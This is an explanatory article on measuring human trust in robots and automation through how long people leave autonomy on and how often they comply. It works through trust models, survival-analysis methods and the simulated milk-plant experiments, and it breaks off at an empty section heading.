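# Measuring human trust in robots by how long autonomy stays on and how often people cooperate

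## What trust in a machine is, and why behaviour is used to measure it

Many researchers who study how people work with robots and other automated systems infer trust from behaviour, mainly from how long a person lets a system run on its own before switching it off and how often the person follows or cooperates with it. For example, an operator at a laptop might watch the camera feed while a robot drives itself through a damaged building, looking for a victim. The operator can switch the autonomy off at any moment and steer with a joypad instead. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) reports a similar experiment. One aim was to learn whether an operator's trust affects how often the robot runs autonomously and how often control changes hands.

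Operators connect taking over from the autonomy with a lack of trust. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 real-world search-and-rescue missions, and in the interviews one operator recalled a stage at which "you just want to take over because you don't trust them". The operator said that the crew had built up trust since then, but that the autonomy had also become much more capable over the past six to twelve months, so the people's attitude and the machine had changed together.

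If an operator takes over from a robot after four minutes, the log records four minutes of autonomy. Whether that time measures trust depends on what trust is.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and compliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. The agent may be a person or a machine acting on the person's behalf. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, call this the most widely adopted definition. An operator who knew for certain what a robot would do, or who would lose nothing if it failed, would have no need to trust it. A researcher therefore learns little about trust from how long an operator leaves a search robot running in an empty car park with nobody to find.

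Trust is a mental state of the operator, while trustworthiness is a property of the robot. Lee and See equate trustworthiness with what the automation can actually do, and they call the match between trust and trustworthiness "calibration".

Reliance and compliance are things the operator does. Reliance means letting a system act without correcting it or taking over. Compliance means acting on a system's recommendation, instruction or alarm. If a robot drives down a corridor without raising an alarm and the operator lets it continue, she relies on it. If it signals a gas leak and she pulls it back, she complies. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of how researchers measure the attitude of trust, describes reliance as passive and compliance as active. An operator can do one without the other, for example by heeding every alarm but refusing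 to let the robot drive itself.

Some older definitions treated trust as a behaviour or as a state of being at risk. Lee and See object that this mixes the effect of trust with other influences on behaviour. They use a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. For example, an operator believes that the robot got past the last three piles of rubble. That belief leads to trust, which is an attitude, and trust leads to an intention to leave the robot alone. The operator then stays off the joypad. Other factors, such as workload and self-confidence (a person's belief that they could do the task well by hand), also affect this process, so Lee and See conclude that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

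### The model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman

Measurement researchers rely most on a model from management studies to explain the steps between belief and action. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed it in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* to explain why one particular person in an organisation trusts another. They complained that earlier work had confused trust with its causes and results, and in their model trust is only one of six parts. They warned that the model's propositions might not hold outside organisations, but automation researchers adopted it widely.

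The model begins with perceived trustworthiness, meaning what the truster believes about the other party. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability (competence in the relevant domain), benevolence (wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (keeping to principles that the truster accepts). A robot has abilities, but calling it benevolent stretches the word, and Kohn and colleagues say that this part of the model transfers least well from people to machines. Lee and See use a parallel set for automation: performance (how reliably it does the job), process (whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it as its designers intended). An operator might rate a search robot high on performance after it has cleared ten rooms, then think less of it after learning that it was designed for warehouses.

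Propensity to trust is a stable trait of the person doing the trusting. It matters most before that person has any evidence about the other party, so two operators meeting the same robot for the first time may start with different levels of trust. It also affects how they interpret later evidence.

Mayer and colleagues define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control that party. Mayer and colleagues also argue that the question "Do you trust them?" makes no sense without saying what for. An operator may trust a robot on flat floors but not on stairs.

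This willingness involves risk only when somebody acts on it. Perceived risk, the fourth part, covers what the truster thinks she could gain or lose for reasons outside her relationship with the other party. In the search, that would include how little time the victim has left and how much the robot cost. In the model, the truster takes the risk when her trust is greater than the perceived risk and declines it when her trust is lower. Mayer and colleagues call the act "risk taking in relationship". For the operator, it means leaving the autonomy on.

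The last part is the outcome. A good outcome raises the truster's view of the other party's ability, benevolence or integrity and a bad one lowers it, which affects trust the next time. An operator who takes over from a robot learns less about it than one who lets it continue, because she doesn't see how it would have performed.

Suppose the operator's trust is 6 out of 10. In an empty corridor she puts the risk at 3 and leaves the robot alone. At the top of a stairwell, with a victim at the bottom, she puts it at 8 and takes over. The log records a switch, although her trust has not changed. A colleague whose trust is 4 would also have left the robot alone in the corridor, so their log entries there would be the same. Each entry shows only whether the operator's trust was above or below the perceived risk.

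Mayer and colleagues add that behaviour counts as risk-taking when the truster is vulnerable and cannot monitor or control the other party. They regard monitoring as a sign that the truster is not taking the risk. This condition fits a supervised robot badly, because an operator watching the camera feed with a thumb on the switch risks much less than one who has turned to other work, even if both leave autonomy on for the same four minutes.

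The two definitions of trust differ slightly: one describes an attitude and the other a willingness, which Lee and See class with intentions. *Trust Us*, which analyses this pair, puts them in a sequence in which a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk, and trust as an intention results. Under both definitions, behaviour comes after trust.

### Three families of measures

Mayer and colleagues wrote that studying trust requires a survey or similar instrument that measures the willingness to be vulnerable, whereas studying risk-taking requires observing actual behaviour. Kohn and colleagues collected about thirty measures from the literature on trust in automation and assigned nearly all of them to parts of the Mayer model.

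Sixteen of the measures are self-reports, in which people state their trust or their view of the machine. They range from a 12-item checklist to single questions such as "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" Four are physiological: eye movements, sweating of the skin, heart rate and brain activity. Eye tracking is the best established of these, and it assumes that people look more often at a machine they trust less. The remaining nine are behavioural. Kohn and colleagues place most of them at the risk-taking step and write that "strictly speaking, they are not measures of the Trust construct", because perceived risk and context come between trust and behaviour. Researchers still call them trust measures, but they are better described as proxies, observable things that stand in for trust because nobody can observe it directly.

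The table lists the nine, and its last column marks those that belong to autonomy-on time or the cooperation rate. Autonomy-on time is how long a system runs on its own before a person switches it off or takes over, or the share of a task it spends running on its own. The cooperation rate is the share of opportunities in which a person follows, helps or cooperates with the system.

| Behavioural measure | What the researcher records | Part of the Mayer model | Belongs to |
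|---|---|---|---|
| Combined team performance | How well person and machine do together | Outcomes | – |
| Compliance or agreement rate | How often the person follows recommendations or alarms | Risk-taking | Cooperation rate |
| Decision time | How long the person takes to accept or reject advice | Risk-taking | – |
| Delegation | Whether the person hands over a task they could do themselves | Risk-taking | – |
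| Stakes in an economic trust game | How much money the person sends to the machine as partner | Risk-taking | Cooperation rate, in games |
| Intervention (takeover) | Whether and when the person seizes control | Risk-taking | Autonomy-on time |
| Reliance | Whether the person leaves the machine uncorrected | Risk-taking | Autonomy-on time |
| Response time | How fast the person reacts to an event that falls to the machine | None given | – |
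| Verification | How often the person double-checks the machine | Risk-taking | – |

Reliance and takeover both record whether a person leaves the robot in control, so both are used to calculate autonomy-on time. The trust game fits cooperation rate less well because its result is an amount of money, while a rate is calculated from a count of choices.

Kohn and colleagues made most of the classifications by their own judgement. They say that researchers do not use outcomes as a stand-in for trust, yet they class team performance as an outcome, and tightly controlled studies with a machine that makes no errors have used it as a stand-in for trust. They also left "robot" out of their search terms to keep the number of results manageable, so they found studies of robots only through reference lists and experts' suggestions.

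### Why researchers want behavioural measures

Questionnaires are still the most common way to measure trust. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on the unease that almost-human machines provoke, counts 46 studies that measured trust or a closely related concept by self-report alone and 7 that used people's decisions or actions. In five of those seven, participants based their decisions on a hypothetical scenario or a static picture, not a live agent. In another review, *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 23.5% of the robot studies combined several kinds of measure.

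Questionnaires are cheap and fit almost any task, but people have to stop work to answer them. In an experiment, the pause can change the task and make people do it worse. In a real emergency, it would be unacceptable. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (2022) describes a project that looked for non-invasive ways to gauge an operator's trust, so as not to disturb control of the robot. Operators already switch between manual and autonomous driving as part of their job, so a researcher only has to record the switches.

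Asking people about their trust after a run avoids the interruption but loses detail. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, argue that a rating taken at the end of a run masks how trust rose and fell during it. Such a rating is also biased towards whatever happened first and last. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its two questionnaires and interprets them alongside behavioural records. One of the questionnaires had very high internal consistency (an alpha of .95), but a scale whose items agree with one another can still miss what happened minute by minute.

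A log of switches covers the whole run, but between two switches it shows only that trust has stayed above the perceived risk. It does not show whether trust is sinking slowly towards that threshold. Researchers often discard part of the timing as well. Kohn and colleagues give the example of a person who complies four times and refuses once, which becomes a "trust rate" of 0.8 that does not record when the refusal came. They advise pairing behavioural measures with a validated questionnaire, and find that few studies do so.

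### Levels of autonomy and human-robot teams

A robot's level of autonomy is the degree to which it makes its own decisions. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) describes levels ranging from pure teleoperation, where a person controls everything, to full autonomy. Some robots can move between levels during a task. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) used just two levels, manual and automatic, and participants could switch a simulated robot between them at any time by pressing a button. With more levels, an operator can reduce the robot's autonomy without removing it entirely, so a researcher must decide what counts as "off".

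It also matters who can switch the autonomy level. In a human-initiative system only the operator can change it, so every change reflects a person's decision. In a mixed-initiative system the robot can change it too, so a researcher has to separate the robot's switches from the operator's before interpreting them. Sometimes no one switches at all. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, according to *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy*, robots with autonomous functions were purely teleoperated because of a lack of trust.

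The search operator and her robot form what *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) calls a supervisory collaboration, in which the person delegates, oversees and may take control when the robot goes wrong. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues expect robots to become teammates more than tools as their abilities grow. Kohn and colleagues review work on one operator supervising automation, which they distinguish from human-autonomy teams, whose members have distinct roles and depend on one another's work.

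The level of autonomy also limits comparisons between measures of trust. A person using a decision aid can accept or reject its advice, but a person who distrusts an autonomous robot must decide whether to take complete control. Kohn and colleagues suspect that this decision may involve several mental processes that the simpler choice does not, which would make compliance and takeover incomparable. If they are right, following 80% of a robot's advice does not indicate the same amount of trust as leaving it running for 80% of a mission.

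## How long the autonomy stays on: defining and computing the measure

Two operators can each leave a robot's autonomy on for 80% of a mission and still behave very differently. Suppose both search the same building for 60 minutes. Operator A lets the robot drive itself for 40 minutes, steers by hand for 12, and then hands control back for the last 8. Operator B takes over for one minute in every five, twelve times in all. Both robots drive themselves for a total of 48 minutes.

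### Four quantities under one name

Researchers can compute at least four numbers from logs like these, and operators A and B tie on only one of them. In the formulas below, T is the length of the task, n is the number of takeovers and D is the total time autonomy is switched off. Autonomy first comes on at time t₀, and the operator takes over at t₁ and switches it back on at t₂. The last row assumes that a robot failure prompted every takeover.

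| Quantity | Formula | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first switch-off | t₁ − t₀ | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Share of task time in autonomous mode | (T − D) / T | 80% | 80% |
| Takeovers per hour | n / T | 1 | 12 |
| Time spent switched off after a failure | t₂ − t₁ | 12 minutes | 1 minute |

The total time the autonomy is switched off, D, equals the number of takeovers multiplied by their average length. If one operator takes over once for 12 minutes and another takes over twelve times for 1 minute each, D is 12 minutes for both. Over 60 minutes, the share of time the autonomy stays on is therefore 1 − 12/60, or 80%, for each operator.

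The time to first switch-off suggests that A trusted the robot more, because A waited ten times as long to switch it off, but the time spent switched off after a failure suggests that B did. A researcher cannot tell from the log alone which operator trusted the robot more, because an operator may take over when the risk rises even if her trust has not changed.

If the task begins under manual control, the time to first switch-off is measured from when the operator turns the autonomy on. The measure is therefore undefined for an operator who never turns it on, although she may trust the robot least. It also ignores everything after the first takeover, including A's decision to give control back.

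A researcher who reports takeovers per hour has to choose which hours to count. Suppose an operator drives by hand for 50 minutes, leaves the autonomy on for 10 and takes over twice in those 10. She makes 2 takeovers per hour of the task but 12 per hour of autonomy. *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, proposes counting interventions per unit of time. It defines interventions as unplanned interactions, so stopping the robot for a scheduled battery change would not count.

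The time autonomy stays off after a failure is counted from the takeover, not from the failure. The delay between the two depends heavily on whether the operator was watching. Steinfeld and colleagues treat that delay as a separate measure, intervention response time, and divide it into the time for the robot's request to arrive, the time to notice it, the time to understand the situation and plan, and the time to act. Returning control to the robot is a separate decision from taking over. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* that drops in reliability changed both how often and when people switched modes. According to *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, the participants waited longer to return to autonomy than to leave it.

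The share of task time is the easiest of the four to compute, but it may describe the robot more than the operator. Steinfeld and colleagues class it as a measure of system performance and list trust among the metrics for social tasks. They call a system 80% effective if it is meant to be fully autonomous but a person has to intervene 20% of the time. One paper could therefore report 80% as a measure of a robot's performance while another reported it as evidence of people's trust.

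*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control* reports the share of time spent in autonomy separately from the number of switches between modes. Ten operators who alone could change the mode spent an average of 79.9% of their time in autonomy, and ten who shared that power with the robot spent 76.8%. The standard deviation was almost 20 percentage points in both groups. Trust ratings did not correlate with the share or the number of switches in either group. This is weak evidence that the measures are unrelated to trust, because the groups were small and nearly everyone trusted the robot, with average ratings of 4.39 and 4.71 out of 5. The experimenters also influenced the share by adding two disturbances to every trial. They added 30 seconds of noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made autonomy worse, and 30 seconds of a puzzle that distracted the operator from driving.

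The number of mode switches can also change without a change in trust. Yanco, in *Designing Robots for Humans*, reports that giving operators feedback increased mode switching but did not change trust.

### Runs that end before anyone switches off

Experiments often end while the autonomy is still on. Suppose a researcher caps ten runs at 30 minutes. Operators switch the autonomy off at 5, 8, 12 and 20 minutes in four of them, and the other six reach the cap. Those six runs are censored, meaning that the time to switch-off would have been longer than 30 minutes by an unknown amount.

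The average of the four switch-off times is (5 + 8 + 12 + 20) / 4 = 11.25 minutes. It leaves out the six operators who kept the autonomy on longest, so it is far too low. It can also rise when operators rely on the robot slightly less. If one of those six had switched off at 29 minutes, the average would be 14.8 minutes.

If the researcher includes all ten runs and counts each censored one as 30 minutes, the average is (45 + 180) / 10 = 22.5 minutes. This is the average time people left autonomy on during the first 30 minutes. It still underestimates how long they would leave it on, and it depends on the cap. If the researcher had waited an hour and nobody else had switched autonomy off, the average would be 40.5 minutes.

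She can also divide the total running time by the number of switch-offs, which gives 225 / 4 = 56.25 minutes. That is longer than any of the runs, and it is a good estimate only if operators are equally likely to switch off in every minute. If that constant rate is λ, a run that ends in a switch-off after t minutes contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood, and a censored run of t minutes contributes e^(−λt), the probability that it lasted at least that long. Multiplying the ten terms gives λ⁴e^(−225λ), which is largest when λ = 4/225, or about 1.07 switch-offs per hour of autonomy. That is one every 56.25 minutes, the same as the first calculation.

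That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only four switch-offs. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 22 to 206 minutes. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. The first 15 minutes of each run add up to 130 minutes, in which operators switched the autonomy off three times, or 1.4 times per hour. In the remaining 95 minutes they switched it off once, or 0.6 times per hour. Operators may relax once they have watched a robot for a while, but with so few switch-offs the difference could easily be chance.

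### Survival analysis

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with censored data, such as records of patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. Here, the survival function, S(t), is the probability that an operator has not switched the autonomy off by time t. The hazard, λ(t), is the rate at which operators switch it off at time t among those who have not yet done so. Each function determines the other, because λ(t) = −S′(t) / S(t).

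The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the survival function without assuming that the hazard is constant. At every switch-off, the researcher counts the runs still going just before it, works out the fraction that continue, and multiplies the previous estimate by that fraction.

| Switch-off at | Runs still going just before | Fraction that continue | Estimated S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
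| 8 minutes | 9 | 8/9 | 0.8 |
| 12 minutes | 8 | 7/8 | 0.7 |
| 20 minutes | 7 | 6/7 | 0.6 |

The median time to switch-off is the time at which S(t) falls to 0.5. In this experiment S(t) stays above 0.5, because six of the ten operators still had the autonomy on at the end, so the researcher can say only that the median is more than 30 minutes. If she assumed a constant hazard, she could estimate the median as 56.25 × ln 2 = 39 minutes, but this would extrapolate beyond the period she observed.

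When all runs have the same cap, S(t) is the fraction of runs still going, and the method adds little. It becomes useful when runs end early for reasons unrelated to the operator. If the radio link had failed 10 minutes into one of the six censored runs, that run would count among those still going at 5 and 8 minutes but not afterwards. The fractions at 12 and 20 minutes would then be 6/7 and 5/6, and the final estimate would be 0.57. Discarding the run would give 5/9, or 0.56, and would ignore the 10 minutes in which the operator left the robot alone.

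A researcher can also use the Cox proportional hazards model to test whether trust predicts when operators switch autonomy off. The model multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each variable. With one variable x, the hazard is λ(t) = λ₀(t) × e^(βx). If x is an operator's trust rating before the run, each extra point of trust multiplies the hazard by e^β, which should be less than 1 if trust keeps autonomy on.

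Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) used this kind of model in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* to study when people choose to report a change in their trust. Their 65 participants told a robot arm in a simulated space station where to put storage blocks, and could move a trust slider at any time. Once the robot had placed a block, the hazard of moving the slider was about 7 times higher for the first three blocks of a trial and about 10 times higher for the last one. Neither the participant's trust nor the robot's success had much effect on when participants moved the slider.

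The model covers only the 556 attempts, out of 2,061, in which somebody moved the slider. Dekarske and colleagues argue that a censored model did not suit their task because participants had to respond before the next attempt, which soon began. For switch-offs, leaving out the runs in which nobody switched the autonomy off would repeat the mistake that produced 11.25 minutes in the example above.

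### Counting the reasons apart

Operators switch autonomy off for many reasons, and only some of them involve trust. Suppose the operators who switched off at 5 and 12 minutes expected the robot to hit something, while the one at 8 minutes wanted to change the battery and the one at 20 minutes had found the victim. The rate of switch-offs caused by worry about the robot is then 2/225 per minute, or 0.53 per hour. This is half the overall rate, so a researcher who counted all four switch-offs would overstate distrust. A log of switches does not include the reasons, so she has to ask the operators or study the recordings.

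Statisticians call these reasons competing risks, because whichever comes first prevents the researcher from seeing the others. The operator who stopped to change the battery might have taken over two minutes later out of worry. Treating her run as censored at 8 minutes gives a Kaplan–Meier survival estimate of 9/10 × 7/8 = 0.79 for worry alone. This implies that 21% of operators switched off out of worry, when 2 out of 10 did. The figures differ because the method estimates what would have happened if nobody had stopped for another reason. The gap is small here, but it grows as more runs end for other reasons.

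Treating a run as censored also assumes that whatever ended it had nothing to do with how close the operator was to taking over. Robots that can change mode themselves may break this assumption. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control*, the robot's controller compared its speed with an ideal planner's and switched modes when it fell too far short. The developers set the controller's parameters using mode switches that human operators had made in earlier experiments. If the controller works as intended, the robot gives up control at about the time the operator would have taken it. Treating those runs as censored would then make the remaining operators look more trusting than they were.

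### Neglect time and neglect tolerance

Robotics researchers also measure how long people can leave a robot alone, usually to find out how many robots one person can manage. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the expected time that a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold, and interaction time as how long the person must then spend with it to bring it back to peak performance. It calls the pair neglect tolerance. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) uses that term for neglect time alone.

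Olsen and Goodrich explain the idea with a robot that drives in a given compass direction until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. On any one trip, its effectiveness stays constant and then falls to zero. Obstacles are at different distances on different trips, so the average over many trips is a curve that slopes down gradually. The neglect time is the time at which this curve falls to the lowest effectiveness the researcher will accept. A higher threshold gives the same robot a shorter neglect time.

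If NT is the neglect time and IT the interaction time, the robot takes up a fraction IT / (IT + NT) of the person's time. The number of similar robots that one person can manage, called the fan-out, is at most 1 + NT / IT. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, expect robots with high neglect tolerance and lower interaction time to have a higher fan-out. A robot that can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention takes up 20% of a person's time, so she could manage up to five of them. If she gave one robot exactly the attention it needed and steered it by hand during that time, its autonomy would be on for 80% of the task. The robot's limits would determine that figure, regardless of how much she trusted it.

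Crandall and colleagues measured neglect time by setting how long operators had to neglect the robot. Forty students with no experience of the robots guided simulated ones through mazes. They could attend to a robot for as long as they liked, but when they finished, the software locked them out for a random period and gave them a second robot or arithmetic problems. The lockout lasted between 10 and 60 seconds for robots that followed a list of waypoints. Because the lockout's length did not depend on how much a student trusted the robot, the results show how well the robot performed alone but provide almost no evidence of whether anyone would choose to leave it.

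Performance was the robot's progress towards its goal, as a fraction of the most it could have made at top speed. In mazes of moderate complexity, robots that followed waypoints were still performing at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds alone. Robots that people drove by joystick, or told what to do at the next junction, were at or near zero. Crandall and colleagues then tested eight students with a real robot in a condemned building. The waypoint robot lost some of its advantage, because points on the map did not always match the right places in the building, but it still tolerated neglect better.

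Neglect time therefore depends on the robot, the interface and the surroundings. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer could raise neglect time by slowing a robot down, because the robot would take longer to reach the next place where it got stuck. The operator could look away for longer but would have no new reason to trust the robot.

People can also neglect a robot for a long time because it has nothing useful to do. Crandall and colleagues used the neglect and interaction times from one group of people to predict how quickly another 24 people would complete a search with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex ones, people who gave most of their robots junction-by-junction instructions finished much faster than predicted. They had spread the robots around the maze and ignored any that had no target nearby.

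Trust can affect the measure if the operator is free to intervene. Olsen and Goodrich describe two ways to measure neglect tolerance. The first gives a robot a random starting point and goal, and times how long it makes acceptable progress by itself. The second times real use, from one instruction until the robot's performance falls below the threshold or the person gives a new instruction. The second method captures problems that people notice before the robot does, such as a dead end, but its result depends on the user. "If the user does not trust the robot they will intervene much sooner", they write.

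In survival analysis terms, timing real use records whichever comes first, a decline in the robot's performance or the person's intervention. If the robot's performance declines after 10 minutes, we know only that the person's patience would have lasted more than 10 minutes. If the person steps in after 4, we know only that the robot could have coped for more than 4. Averaging the two kinds of ending therefore measures neither the robot's ability nor the person's patience. Steinfeld and colleagues make a similar point about neglect tolerance, which they consider useful only as an overall measure of autonomy because it combines the complexity of the task, the robot's ability, the interface and the user.

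Rosenthal and Carter (2021), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, use the term in another sense, to mean a person's willingness to do their own task while the robot acts autonomously. Sixty participants played the video game Snake while a small robot crossed a large map, and pressed a button whenever the robot entered certain squares. Half of them had heard that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Rosenthal and Carter treated slower and less successful play as a sign that people were watching the robot more and trusting it less. By this measure, people who had heard the explanation concentrated more on the game in the early trials, but the difference disappeared by the third trial.

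The robot followed a fixed path without sensing where it was, and the button only made a computer beep. Nobody could take over, so the autonomy was on for 100% of every run. The explanation could not have changed how long the robot performed acceptably by itself, so neglect time, as Crandall and colleagues define it, was the same whether or not people had heard the explanation. The difference in play came from people's attention, which may reflect trust but may also reflect knowing what the robot was supposed to do. People also pressed fewer game keys around the time of an error. Rosenthal and Carter interpret this as closer monitoring, but people also had to reach for the button to report the error.

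## What experiments on switching autonomy off have found

To test whether people leave autonomy on longer when they trust it more, researchers have to record when people switch it on and off and ask the same people how much they trust it. Lee and See cite several laboratory studies as evidence that trust affects whether people rely on automation. Some of the best known used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant.

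### The simulated milk plant

Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray used the plant for experiments in the 1980s. Jieun Lee (2020) repeated their work with a rebuilt version in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. In Lee's version, raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater. A valve then sends milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat, discards hotter milk because it has burned, and returns colder milk to the main vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible while keeping about 500 litres in the main vat. The plant crashes if the main vat runs dry.

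The operator always sets the heating by hand, but she can run the pump in manual mode, where she types in a target flow rate, or in automatic mode, where the pump adjusts itself to match the milk coming into the plant. She can change modes at any time, so autonomy-on time is the share of time the pump spends in automatic mode. After every run, she rates how much she trusts the pump. The researcher programs the pump, so he or she knows exactly how well it works and can make it fail on purpose.

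### Trust and self-confidence

John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reports four experiments on a plant of this kind with three automatic controllers. Moray chaired Lee's doctoral committee, and the two published journal articles on the work in 1992 and 1994.

In the first experiment, operators rated their trust as the plant developed faults. A fault affected trust for several trials, whether it was brief or continuous. According to Jieun Lee's summary of the work, trust began to recover even while a fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level.

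In the second experiment, operators also rated their self-confidence in controlling the plant by hand. John Lee found that trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how operators divided the work between themselves and the automatic controllers. An operator who trusts a controller may still do the job by hand if she thinks she can do it better, or she may leave on a controller she has little trust in because she has even less confidence in herself.

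Suppose two people each supervise a search robot for an hour, and rate both their trust in it and their own driving from 0 to 10. Suppose also that the share of time each leaves the autonomy on is

50% + 10% × (trust − self-confidence).

The experienced operator rates her trust in the robot at 8 and her self-confidence at 6. The trainee rates hers at 4 and 2. The difference is 2 for both, so both leave the autonomy on for 70% of the hour, or 42 minutes. A researcher who had only the logs would conclude that they trusted the robot equally, although the experienced operator's trust rating is twice the trainee's. If the trainee then takes a driving course and her self-confidence rises to 5, she leaves the autonomy on for only 40% of the hour, or 24 minutes, even though her trust in the robot hasn't changed.

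The formula and its numbers are invented, and John Lee's model was more complicated. He used a time series model, which relates each value in a sequence to earlier ones and can represent inertia, the tendency to stay in the current mode. In a simple version, the share of time in autonomy on each run is 60% of the previous run's share plus 40% of the share that the formula above gives. Suppose the robot hits a wall and the experienced operator's trust drops from 8 to 4. The formula now gives 30%, but her share falls from 70% to 54% on the next run, then to 44% and 39%. A researcher who looked only at the run after the collision would see less than half of the eventual change.

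John Lee's model, combined with each operator's individual bias, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three controllers. The model still described what operators did in the third experiment, which introduced different faults. Operators' individual biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. Because the percentages cover trust, self-confidence and individual bias together, they don't show that a researcher could infer one person's trust in a controller from how much that person used it.

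The fourth experiment examined which information operators looked at. They monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, which fits Mayer and colleagues' view that monitoring is a sign that the truster is not taking the risk.

### Operators who stayed in manual control until the plant failed

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that when disturbances made the plant harder to control by hand, few operators switched to the automation, even when staying in manual control led to catastrophic failure. If people chose a mode by comparing their trust with their self-confidence, operators should have switched as they lost control. Effort does not explain why so few did, because engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command. Operators did switch to manual when faults made automatic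 control impossible.

Lee and Moray conclude that operators were biased towards persisting with manual control. The two situations are not quite equivalent, though, because an operator whose automatic controller has stopped working has to take over, whereas one who is struggling by hand can always hope that her next command will work. The operators may also have blamed the disturbance rather than their own skill, which would have kept their self-confidence high.

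Either way, these operators' logs would show very little automatic control before the failure. A researcher who measures trust by how long autonomy stays on might interpret that as strong distrust, when the operators may have just kept doing what they were already doing. A person's starting mode can therefore affect her autonomy-on time. In the mixed-initiative robot experiment described earlier, operators likewise waited longer to return to autonomy than to leave it.

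### Muir and Moray, and an attempt to repeat their work

In two experiments with the plant, published in 1996, Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Operators preferred to do the job by hand when they distrusted the automation, and monitored it less when they trusted it more.

Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it significantly, even one that had no effect on how well the plant ran. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component. Similarly, an operator who notices that a robot reports its speed wrongly might begin to doubt its steering and take over, even though it steers well.

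Muir and Moray also asked how trust develops. They distinguished predictability (whether the machine behaves consistently), dependability (whether the operator can count on it to do its job) and faith (whether she expects it to cope with situations she has not yet seen). Early on, faith was the best predictor of overall trust, then dependability, and finally predictability. Muir and Moray had expected predictability to matter most at the start.

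Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure and found a different pattern. According to Jieun Lee's thesis, twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan trained for 8 to 17 sessions, until they could keep their score above 80% for four runs. Each student then operated nine versions of the plant four times, with the versions combining three kinds of pump and three kinds of display. The pump either delivered exactly what the operator requested, pumped 10% too much, or missed the target at random. Its display was either accurate, 10% too high, or randomly wrong. Three students let the main vat run empty and crashed the plant, so the analysis covers only nine people.

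Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at all four points that Lee examined. After the students' first experience of the automatic pump, it explained 90% of the variance in trust on its own, compared with 45% for faith. These figures are imprecise because the study had only nine people and their ratings of dependability and predictability overlapped heavily, but faith was never the best predictor.

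The students also used the automation much more, keeping the pump in automatic mode 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original study. Lee reports a t-value of 50 for this gap, which is implausibly large for nine people whose shares of time in automatic mode had a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points. The test appears to compare the averages of the nine plant versions instead of the people. The evidence for the gap is therefore weaker than a t-value of 50 would normally indicate.

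Lee offers two main explanations. Automation was far more common in 2018, when the new experiment took place, than in the 1980s, so people may have been more willing to rely on it. Or the students may have found manual control so difficult in their first practice session that they lost confidence in themselves. In interviews, students said they chose automatic mode because the task was hard and they expected the automation to score better. If so, self-doubt partly explains why they left the pump in automatic mode for more than five times as long, and the difference doesn't mean they trusted the machine five times as much.

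Several other differences could have contributed. The students were Japanese, and Lee notes that cultures differ in how readily people trust. Lee also lacked some of the original plant's settings and used a default pump rate of 20 litres per second, although the picture in the original paper showed 80. Three of the twelve students did not notice that the plant had errors.

Lee, Yamani and colleagues conclude that dependability is a critical predictor of trust, and that researchers need to study more modern automation. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records the attempt as "failed", citing the mismatch in data patterns. In the new data, students who trusted the pump more still tended to use it more, though the relationship was much weaker than a "high" correlation implies.

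### Mobile robots that become unreliable

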